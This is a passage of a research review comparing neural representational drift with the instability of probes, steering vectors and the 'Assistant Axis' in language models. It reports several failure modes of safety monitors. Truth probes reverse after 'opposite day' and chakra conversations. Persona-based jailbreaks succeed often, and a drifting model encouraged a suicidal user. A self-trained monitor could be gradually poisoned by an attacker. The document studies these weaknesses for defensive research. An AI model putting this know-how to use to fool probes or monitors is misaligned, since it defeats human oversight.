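A reader neuron can also adjust as the code changes. Suppose it receives signals from 100 cells that fire before left turns, and that each day five of them stop doing so and five other cells start. On the second day, 95 of the original cells still fire before left turns, so the reader still fires before nearly every one. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between cells that are active together. The five new cells fire at the same time as the reader, so their connections to it grow, while the connections from the five lost cells weaken. Homeostasis keeps the reader's overall activity within its usual range. After 20 days, a reader with fixed connections would have only about 36% of its original cells left (0.95²⁰), but one that learns would have replaced the cells it lost.

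The reader uses its own output as the training label, so it needs no external error signal. Rule and O'Leary modelled this process in 2022 as "self-healing codes". In their model, Hebbian learning and homeostasis let single neurons follow a gradually changing population, and feedback within a group of readers corrected some of the remaining errors.

This only works if the code changes slowly compared with the learning. If 60 of the 100 cells changed overnight, the reader's output would often be wrong, and it would then learn from those errors as if they were correct. The reader also needs practice to keep up with the code. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that an animal could lose an association it doesn't use for a long time, because the code would keep changing while the reader stayed the same. An outside signal, such as a missing reward after a wrong turn, could correct errors that the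 reader cannot detect from its own output.

### Aligning activity across days

These questions matter in practice for brain-computer interfaces, which translate recorded brain activity into, for instance, the movement of a cursor for a paralysed person. When the recorded signals change, the cursor becomes hard to control. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the decoder by asking the user to attempt known movements, which takes time and effort.

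One alternative relies on a few shared patterns that account for most of a population's activity, so that perhaps ten numbers can describe the state of a hundred neurons. On the first day, researchers find these patterns and fit a decoder to their strengths instead of to single neurons. Later, they find the patterns again in whichever neurons they can record. They fit a map, often a rotation, from the new patterns to the old ones and apply the original decoder to the result.

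In 2020 Gallego and colleagues tested this idea on monkeys that had repeated a reaching task for up to two years. Once aligned, the shared patterns in motor and related areas were stable enough to decode movements over the whole period. Fixed decoders that used the recorded neurons directly became much worse. The alignment used movements that the researchers had matched across days, so it required knowing what the monkeys were doing.

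Degenhart and colleagues removed that requirement in a study from the same year. Monkeys controlled a cursor with signals recorded by electrodes in their motor cortex, and the researchers severely and abruptly disturbed those signals. A procedure then realigned the shared patterns without information about where the monkey meant to move the cursor. The monkeys regained good control, and in some comparisons the procedure did better than recalibration with known targets. The experiment tested repair after a change in the recorded signals, whatever its cause, so it does not show that brains handle their own drift this way.

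Alignment can succeed only if the relations between activity patterns survive. Deitch and colleagues found that in the visual cortex, two moments of a film that produced similar activity in one session also did so days later, even though individual neurons responded differently. This structure looked more stable when they included more neurons. In the piriform cortex, however, Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between responses to different odours changed over a month. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* presents a computer model in which the main shared patterns likewise drift in the piriform cortex but stay stable in the olfactory bulb.

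Even a perfectly preserved structure may not be enough to recover the labels. If three odours produce equally different patterns, the patterns form an equilateral triangle, which fits onto its earlier position in six ways. Only one of these matches each odour with itself. To find it, an alignment method needs asymmetry in the data, a few unchanged neurons, or a few labelled examples.

### Why codes drift

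Drift may simply be noise. Connections between neurons constantly grow and shrink, even when an animal learns nothing new. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) describes a model in which each connection changes randomly, in proportion to its current strength. These random changes alone were enough to account for the drift that Schoonover and colleagues observed, and they also produced a realistic mix of many weak connections and a few strong ones.

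*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* points out that several findings do not fit the idea that drift is pure noise, which should not depend on what the animal experiences. The effect of experience also differs between brain regions. Daily exposure to an odour slows drift in the piriform cortex's response to that odour, whereas repeated visits to an environment can speed up drift in the hippocampus.

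Drift may instead be a by-product of continued learning. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, shows how this can happen after a network has already mastered its task. In one example, a network turns an input *x* with 50 numbers into an output *y* = W*x* with 30. After each input, the weights change by

ΔW = η*y*(*x* − Wᵀ*y*)ᵀ,

where η sets the speed of learning. This rule teaches the network to represent the 30 dimensions in which inputs vary most and to ignore the other 20. Once it has done so, each input splits into a part *r* that the network represents and a part *u* that it ignores. The output depends only on *r*, and the bracket reduces to *u*, so

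ΔW = ηW*r u*ᵀ.

An input with only one of the two parts doesn't change the weights, but most inputs contain both, so nearly every input changes them slightly. Further learning corrects any loss of performance without returning the weights to their earlier values. The network therefore drifts along its solution manifold, and its representations rotate.

Pashakhanloo found that drift speeds up when the ignored part of the input varies more or has more dimensions. This also held in networks trained by gradient descent, the method behind modern AI models. Random noise in the connections would produce drift with a different geometry, so researchers could in principle use recordings to tell which of the two causes the drift.

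Real learning has had less consistent effects on drift. When Driscoll and colleagues taught their mice new cues, the code for the old cues drifted from day to day at about the same rate as before. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite an experiment in which visits to new environments slowed drift in the code for a familiar one, and a theoretical study of artificial networks that predicts the opposite.

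In a third account, drift has a direction. Noise in training can favour some solutions over others that perform equally well, an effect known as implicit regularization. Small random changes to the weights are less likely to push a network out of a solution that tolerates them, so the network tends to end up in such a solution. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that brains may reach more robust solutions in this way, with fewer active neurons and stronger connections. They still regard drift as a by-product of balancing learning with memory and doubt that it improves learning by itself. If this account is right, drift should slow down or change character as the network settles, whereas drift from pure noise would continue indefinitely.

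### Brains and frozen probes

Van der Veldt and colleagues and Pashakhanloo both compare brains with artificial networks, but they mean networks that are still learning. Applying their findings to probes on language models is an inference, and it is more convincing for shifts caused by model updates than for shifts during a conversation.

A probe left unchanged after a model update is like a decoder fitted to a mouse's brain recordings a month earlier. The model's later layers can change along with its representations, as downstream brain areas can change along with the neural code, but the probe stays fixed. The model's good behaviour is therefore no evidence that the probe still works, just as the mouse's correct turns are no evidence that the old decoder does.

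Model updates also differ from biological drift in ways that affect the choice of repair. The parietal code changed little from one day to the next, so a slowly learning decoder could keep up. A new release can change a model's activations in one step, and a probe retrained on its own output might start with many wrong labels. If developers have kept the probe's training examples, it is easier to refit the probe on those. They can also record every activation exactly, so they know whether they are still measuring the same neuron.

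Representational drift is a poor analogy for what happens in a conversation. In drift, the same input produces different activity at a later time, whereas a probe's scores change during a conversation because the preceding text has changed, while the model stays the same. A closer biological counterpart is remapping, in which hippocampal cells change their place fields when an animal enters a different environment. Mice that explored two arenas with different shapes and colours showed remapping without weeks of drift in between.

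Neurons in the visual cortex responded stably to moving stripes, but the same neurons' responses to natural films were much less stable. By analogy, in both situations, a probe that stays accurate on short, tidy test prompts may still fail on the prompts users send.

Brains also get feedback on their errors, which monitors usually lack. A mouse that turns the wrong way misses its reward, and its brain can use that error to adjust. A monitor retrained on its own output would treat a harmful request it had missed as a harmless example, so an attacker who changed their requests gradually enough could train it to let them through.

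## Experiments with replayed conversations

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true answers from false ones. After a few turns of some conversations, the probe scored the false answers higher than the true ones.

The researchers work at Google DeepMind and ran most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model with published weights. They usually replayed conversations that Gemma had never had, giving it a finished transcript with the original chatbot's name changed to Gemma's. They then measured its activations as though it had written the chatbot's replies.

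### Scoring both answers to a question

For each topic, a language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became correct. "Yes" is therefore the correct answer about as often as "No", so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand.

Generic questions concern basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions relate to a particular conversation. After a conversation about machine consciousness, one question was whether the model experiences qualia (subjective experiences).

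To test a question at some point in a conversation, the researchers added it as the user's next message and wrote the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The probe read the activation at that answer. This let the researchers compare a true and a false answer in the same context, whichever one the model would have chosen. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 90% of the generic questions, with the other 10% held out for testing.

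They summarised the results as a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the probe's score before its conversion into a probability, *a*⁺ is the true answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ is the false one. The sum runs over all questions in a set. A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall, and a negative margin means that false ones do. The table shows a set of two questions with invented scores.

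| Question | True answer | Scores before (true, false) | Difference | Scores after (true, false) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | No | 2, −1 | 3 | −3, 2 | −5 |
| Do you lack conscious experience? | Yes | 1, −1 | 2 | 0, −1 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 5 | | −4 |

The margin becomes negative here even though the probe still ranks the answers to one question correctly. Like AUROC, the margin is unaffected by any change that shifts all scores equally. In the consciousness conversation, besides the reversal, scores for both true and false answers moved somewhat towards "non-factual".

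### Opposite day

A three-turn exchange reversed the original probe. The user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees and then gives two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is much larger than the sun. The announcement alone made the probe much worse at separating true and false answers to held-out questions. After the two wrong answers, the probe scored false answers higher than true ones. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

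Gemma's own answers changed too, with its accuracy on generic factual questions falling from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may therefore have measured which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversations, that is usually the true answer.

To separate the two, the researchers refitted the factuality probe on generic questions, some with no preceding text and some after the opposite-day exchange. In both cases, they labelled the answers by whether they were actually true, so a direction that only followed the expected answer would misclassify the opposite-day examples. They used this refitted probe in their main factuality experiments.

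### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The refitted probe still reversed in two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange with another chatbot about whether that chatbot was conscious. A language model wrote the other for the experiment. In it, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and eventually calls itself a god.

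At the end of both conversations, the probe still separated true from false answers to generic questions, but it scored false answers higher than true ones for questions about the topic of the conversation. The original probe gave similar results, so training on opposite-day examples had not prevented this reversal. The reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the probe reliably detected factuality, starting at around layer 24.

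Gemma's own answers mostly followed the same pattern. The table gives the percentage that were correct, where guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | No preceding text | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
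| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

An operator who tested the probe on a few general-knowledge questions during a conversation would find that it still worked. The results may slightly overstate the probe's stability on generic questions, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled held-out generic questions after these same conversations. The reversal on the conversation's own topic does not depend on this choice.

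The consciousness results need some caution because the researchers count a denial of conscious experience as the true answer, which is disputable. The chakra questions have less contentious answers and gave the same result.

### What strengthens or weakens the reversal

A replayed transcript may contain sentences that Gemma is unlikely to write. The researchers therefore reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, changing the messages only where those replies made it necessary. The probe reversed in much the same way.

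In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores moved back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

Stories changed the scores much less than the conversations did. The scores hardly changed when the user asked for science fiction and the model replied with a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious.

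The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakra conversation. The user tells the model it has been undergoing an evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. This reversed much of the shift in the scores for chakra questions, though the margin stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions got worse, while Gemma's own accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

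The 12B version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4B version showed little change. This does not establish that size itself is the cause, since a small model may make less use of earlier text. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B showed the same opposite-day reversals for factuality and ethics, but with more noise. The researchers could not test it on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without preceding text.

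They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method that finds a direction without labels by looking for consistent scores across the "Yes" and "No" answers to each question. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly when no text came before them. After a conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic questions, so avoiding human labels did not produce a more stable direction.

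### Belief, role or mislabelled direction

The conversation may have changed what the model treats as true, or it may have put the model into a role, so that the activations follow the role's claims. It is also possible that the direction never represented factuality.

Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. A lasting change of belief should not reverse each time the other speaker in an argument takes over, and one exchange of self-criticism should not undo much of it. The weak effect of stories also fits role-play, because a model that writes a story about a conscious machine is not claiming to be one. The similar results for replayed and real conversations are less informative, since each explanation could account for them. If "belief" means only what the model treats as true at a given moment, it could also change at every turn and would differ little from a role.

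The experiments did not independently measure the model's role. Researchers have done so in other work with the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how close a model is to its usual assistant character.

The opposite-day result is good evidence that the original probe did not measure factuality itself. The refitted probe is harder to interpret. It passed the opposite-day test but failed in the chakra conversation. A probe for what the current character believes would do the same, because the character on opposite day knows the truth and says the reverse, while the chatbot in the chakra conversation seems sincere. On this reading, the model is playing a role, and the direction represents the character's beliefs rather than factuality.

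Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of confusion directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one test, the model plays a character called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the instructions leave open whether she will say so. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on simple true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.000, a complete reversal in favour of the character's false beliefs. In another test, the instructions ask for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. Most earlier probes scored "[11]", the wrong answer in the right format, above "(13)", which suggests that they partly measured obedience.

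The remedy resembles the opposite-day training. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model is told to answer wrongly to the probe's training data, and labelled both possible answers by whether they were true. On Gemma 3 27B, AUROC in the Nora test rose to 0.999. They then gave the model one-line instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and used the new probe to score true and false sentences under the same instructions. The probe's AUROC averaged at least 0.900 on each of three models, but was only 0.693 when Gemma 3 27B played a wizard from the world of Harry Potter.

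There therefore seems to be a direction that stays close to factuality across many roles, which makes it more likely that earlier probes had found the wrong direction. But von Klinski and colleagues used single questions and left longer conversations to future work. Their probe also reads the end of a full sentence, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' probe reads a single word. Either difference could explain why similar training data helped in one study but not the other.

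Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much less movement when models played historical figures. They used claims that are false today but that the figure would have accepted, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that an invisible "aether" carries light. When told to play a figure, Llama 3.3 70B identified as that figure in every identity test, but a truth probe scored the outdated claims close to other false claims. Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the outdated claims' scores by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned model stood by such claims only 14.2% of the time. Some deeper forms of training had larger effects.

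These results suggest that playing a role is not enough to reverse a truth probe. In the chakra conversation, the model's turns already contained many claims about the topic of the test questions. Sturgeon and colleagues used instructions and examples that mostly established who the character was. Earlier claims on the same topic may matter more than the role, but neither study varied the two separately.

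Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. They tested few concepts, and they tested few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. They did not find the mechanism behind the changes. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. And because the probe is applied to an answer already in the text, the experiments do not show whether the direction helps to produce answers.

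### Answers that change with context

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar changes by studying only what models say and do. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, they asked models the same questions before and after a task. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading long political texts. The models also changed which tools they chose in tasks where the choice implied an opinion, though not always as much as they changed their answers.

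In the debates, each model was told to defend one side, so its changed answers may partly reflect that it was still playing that role. In the reading task, which assigned no side, masking up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the change. This suggests that a text's general tone matters as well as its specific arguments. Geng and colleagues did not examine activations, so they cannot say what a probe would have shown.

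Shorter conversations can have a similar effect. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used a language model to judge every reply in 289 five-turn conversations. The most common changes were from neutral to agreement with the claim under discussion (76 cases) and from neutral to disagreement (63). The paper interprets this as drift towards the user's side.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of why behaviour can change suddenly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a character, such as a psychopathic one, and measured how likely it was to answer the next question in the same way. They modelled the log-odds of an in-character answer as

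log-odds = *am* + *b* + γN^(1−α),

where N is the number of examples and *m* is the strength of a steering vector for the character. The constant *b* is the model's initial tendency, *a* is the effect of steering, and γ and α describe how quickly the examples add up.

Suppose *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model reaches even odds after 36 examples, because √36 = 6. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds reduces this to 16 examples, and steering that subtracts 2 increases it to 64. When the model is already close to even odds, a small change in steering or context can switch it to a different character. The formula predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98.

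Bigelow and colleagues call these log-odds a belief, by which they mean how strongly the model favours a concept such as a character, so their account is compatible with role-play. They tested only pairs of alternatives and one way of computing steering vectors. Steering also stopped having a regular effect when the vector was too strong.

### Steering that reverses

In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the effect of a steering vector reversed after one of the conversations, whereas in this formula a steering vector pushes behaviour the same way however long the context is. They fitted a new direction to activations just before the model answers, to predict whether the true answer is "Yes". With no preceding text, adding this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often, as intended, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma answer "No" more often. After the consciousness conversation,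 it worked roughly as it had with no preceding text.

Testing the vector only in the consciousness conversation would have revealed no problem. However, the vector comes from a different place in the text than the factuality probe, so this experiment does not show that the probe's own direction causes the model's answers. The vector is also computed with a different formula than the character vectors, which may be why the two results disagree.

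### Features with fixed meanings

The same problem may affect sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers usually assume that a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the standard training objective treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens, and the number of features needed as roughly constant across positions. Real activations fit neither assumption. In the models they studied, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation, and activations became more complex as a text went on.

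Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part that is predictable from the preceding text and a part that is new. In Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part followed the events of a story, while standard sparse autoencoders mostly captured rapid changes from word to word. They did not test whether this split keeps a factuality probe from reversing.

### One harmless earlier turn

Some safety signals change little when the earlier text is short and ordinary. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to decide when to steer a model towards refusing a request. The gate measures the cosine between the last token's activation and a refusal direction in each layer. It opens if the average over all layers is above zero.

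The gate opened for 93.0% of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B when each request came alone, and for 89.5% when each followed a harmless question on a related topic and the model's reply. The rate fell from 94% to 88% on one of the two sets of requests and from 92% to 91% on the other.

The drop is small, but it means the gate missed 21 requests instead of 14. The earlier turn did not ask the model to play a character or make false claims, so the result is weak evidence about conversations like the one about chakras. The test also included only harmful requests, so it does not show whether earlier turns make the gate open more often for harmless ones.

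## Simulated conversations that track a model's persona

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a measure of a model's role, which Lampinen and colleagues' experiments lacked. They computed a direction that runs from other characters towards the default assistant in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), then tracked each model's position along it during simulated conversations.

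### Building the axis

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, including consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. A language model wrote five instructions for each role, and the researchers combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all.

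A role vector is the average activation over all response tokens. Lu and colleagues computed separate vectors for full and partial role-play and dropped those with fewer than ten usable responses, leaving 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differ most. In all three models, the first component ran from bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters to evaluators, reviewers and similar roles. The default assistant lay almost at the evaluator end. On a scale where the outermost roles sit at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the edge, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the other leading components.

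The axis itself comes from a simpler formula:

*v* = mean(*h* | default assistant) − mean(vectors of fully played roles).

The axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in the middle layer of each model. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis with the formula because the first component may represent something else in another model. A model's position on the axis is *v·h*, averaged over the tokens of a response, and a higher value means the model is closer to the assistant.

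Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to be an economist, it claimed to come from São Paulo instead of naming its developer. Persona-based jailbreaks, which tell a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases without steering, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant end made them less effective.

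Much of this structure seems to form before chat training. Lu and colleagues ran the same role-play texts through the base version of Gemma, and the base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's.

### Up to fifteen turns with a simulated user

For the drift experiment, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user. They wrote five user personas for each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. One was a graduate student who wanted to understand why minor feedback from an advisor felt like a threat. Each persona had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The model under test had no system prompt. The researchers repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case the result depended on which model played that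 role.

The models mostly stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This pattern held for all three models with all three simulated users, though the details varied. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most when the subject was AI's inner life.

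These results don't show how often drift happens in conversations with real users, because the simulated user was told, among other things, to evoke interesting persona behaviour. The averages for later turns also cover only conversations that lasted that long, so a change in the average may partly reflect which conversations continued.

### Does drift build up?

Another of Lu and colleagues' results makes it less likely that drift accumulates turn by turn, even though a falling average suggests that it does. They turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and fitted a regression to predict the model's position in its next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in that position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

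Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Positions were lowest after messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for a specific literary voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience. The average position may therefore fall because users' messages become more personal or probing, rather than because the conversation gets longer.

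The 10% figure adds less to this argument than it seems to. Suppose a model had no memory, so that its position depended only on the latest message, which explained 65% of the variance, and on random noise. If the effects of consecutive messages had a correlation of 0.5, because conversations tend to stay on one subject, the latest message would explain only about 12% of the variance in the change in position. The change also depends on the previous message, which the regression leaves out.

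The regression also does not rule out accumulation, because a user's tenth message responds to nine earlier replies and so carries information about the whole conversation. A better test would insert the same message after different conversation histories and compare the model's positions.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests what such a test might find. A user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and Qwen's position dropped. After the user asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the position returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. The drift was therefore reversible in this case, but Qwen could still behave abnormally after its position returned to normal.

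### Position and harmful answers

To test whether a low position predicts harm, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining each of the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. Position in the opening turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn. Position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation).

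Harm also depends on which character the model plays. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Conversations that opened close to the assistant very rarely led to harm, so a position close to it is reassuring. But a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the model was far from the assistant would flag a lot of harmless role-play.

These openings used explicit role instructions, so the correlation may not hold for drift without them. Lu and colleagues offer case studies of that kind of drift. In one, Llama's position fell slowly as a simulated user became more isolated and more attached to the model, and Llama eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

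### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Unlike ordinary steering, their method, activation capping, acts only when the position falls below a minimum τ. With *v* scaled to length 1, it replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*v·h* − τ, 0).

For example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* = (4, −0.5) and τ = 5. The position is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 2, which is 3 below τ, so the formula adds 3*v* and gives (5.8, 1.9), whose position is 5. The part of the activation at right angles to *v* stays the same. If the position had been 7, the minimum in the formula would have been 0 and the activation would not have changed.

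Capping helped only when the researchers applied it to several layers at once. They chose layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. The best value of τ was close to the assistant's average position, so capping also alters many ordinary activations. To check for side effects, the researchers tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% with no overall loss on these tests. At the original success rates, a 60% reduction would leave about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The result may be somewhat optimistic because Lu and colleagues used the same kinds of test to choose among many combinations of layers and minimum values.

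They then replayed the case studies with capping. Llama's replies now acknowledged the suicidal user's distress and suggested contact with other people. But the user's messages were fixed in advance, so the replay doesn't show how a user would have reacted to the new replies.

### Does the axis keep its meaning?

The Assistant Axis is itself a fixed direction, which Lu and colleagues fitted to single answers and then used unchanged in long conversations. Others have used factuality probes in much the same way, and those probes later reversed. A low position on the axis may mean that the model has left the assistant character, or that it is still in character but is consoling somebody, which could produce different activations from debugging code.

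Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers that the assistant and all the roles gave to the same questions, which largely removes the effect of topic. The drift experiment doesn't control for topic, since the conversations that drifted most were also about different things from the rest. The steering results help, but they show what the axis does after short prompts, not whether it still means the same thing at turn 15.

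Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single linear direction probably can't capture the whole assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction, computed from assistant and role-play responses, only as a scale for measuring the effects of steering. It does not treat this as the one true assistant direction.

### Traits under another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives more direct evidence that a persona can change what a direction measures. Researchers usually compute persona vectors from a model in its default assistant role. The paper reports that when the vectors were computed while the model played other characters, the vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas. The differences were consistent across traits and personas,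 and they corresponded to differences in how the vectors affected behaviour and how well probes worked.

A direction can change without making the old one useless, as Tsatsos found with frozen probes, so the change matters mainly if performance also drops. In that case, a default vector may be least reliable when the model is furthest from its default character, which is when a monitor is most needed.

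In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to estimate how much it preferred each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these preferences from its activations. In the default persona, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of about 0.87 with the measured preferences.

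The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil character's preferences, whereas a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences should have scored about −0.146. The probe had partly tracked the new character's preferences, though far less accurately than before.

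The researchers also wrote replies that carried out 500 harmful tasks and harmless versions of the same tasks. They scored both sets of replies with the original probe and with a control probe trained on embeddings from a separate text model. The table shows the average score of the harmful replies minus that of the harmless ones.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
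| Text embeddings | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations reversed, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain the change. Whether this is a failure depends on what the probe is for. It still measured the current character's preferences, though less accurately. But anyone using it to detect harmful content, because the assistant dislikes such content, would have got reversed results.

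Steering also depended on the persona. Adding the probe's direction made the evil character more evil but did not measurably make the default assistant evil. Gilg and colleagues warn that safety probes in general have this weakness, because researchers always fit them on a particular set of personas.

Probes may also transfer more easily to a prompted character than to a trained one. Probes did not transfer in either direction between the default Qwen 3.5 122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues did not run the same comparison on Gemma, so the difference may come from the model rather than the training.

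A persona can even cancel a steering vector's effect. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors for broad personality traits changed a model's answers to multiple-choice personality questions, but they had no effect when the system prompt described a character. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues' vector still influenced which task Gemma chose under every persona they tried. This may be because a character description determines a model's answers about personality more firmly than its choice between two tasks.

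### Settling at a stable level

Other researchers have studied how drift develops over time, mostly by examining what models write. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift settles at a stable level. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user made increasingly conflicting requests. The researchers measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that sticks to its goal.

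They fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = *a* + *b*D(t).

If *b* is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at D = −*a*/*b*, which they call the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 70B, *a* was 15.507 and *b* was −1.049, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

This is weaker evidence for a restoring force than it looks. When *b* is −1, D(t) cancels out and the next value doesn't depend on the current one, so independent random numbers would give the same slope. Eight turns also provide only seven changes, and in such a short series even a random walk, which has no equilibrium, tends to produce a negative slope.

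Some of the other estimates do not fit the theory. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of the rules, *b* was −2.444. With that value of *b*, a score 1 above the equilibrium would lead to one 1.44 below it and then one 2.09 above it, so the swings would grow. Reminders lowered the estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6 for this model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model.

Divergence did not keep rising over these few turns. In a second experiment, where models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%. But the measure also includes every lasting difference between a model and GPT-4.1, such as style, so a model's persona could change while the value stays stable.

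Ko and Geiping (2026) also describe a kind of settling in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had models debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns, and tracked text embeddings of the replies. When a model debated a copy of itself, the embeddings started out similar to those from other models' conversations and gradually moved to a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

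One of Ko and Geiping's statistics adds little support. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take values above 1 as a sign of separation. But the ratio can't be below 1, and two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The plotted paths and the repeated runs, which ended in similar regions, are better evidence. Still, text embeddings measure style and content, so a model may reach its usual debating style without leaving the assistant character.

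### Drift that is there from the start

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 much longer conversations, all real sessions between people and coding agents, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at various points, asked the model an unrelated question about itself, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. They compared this score with the score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

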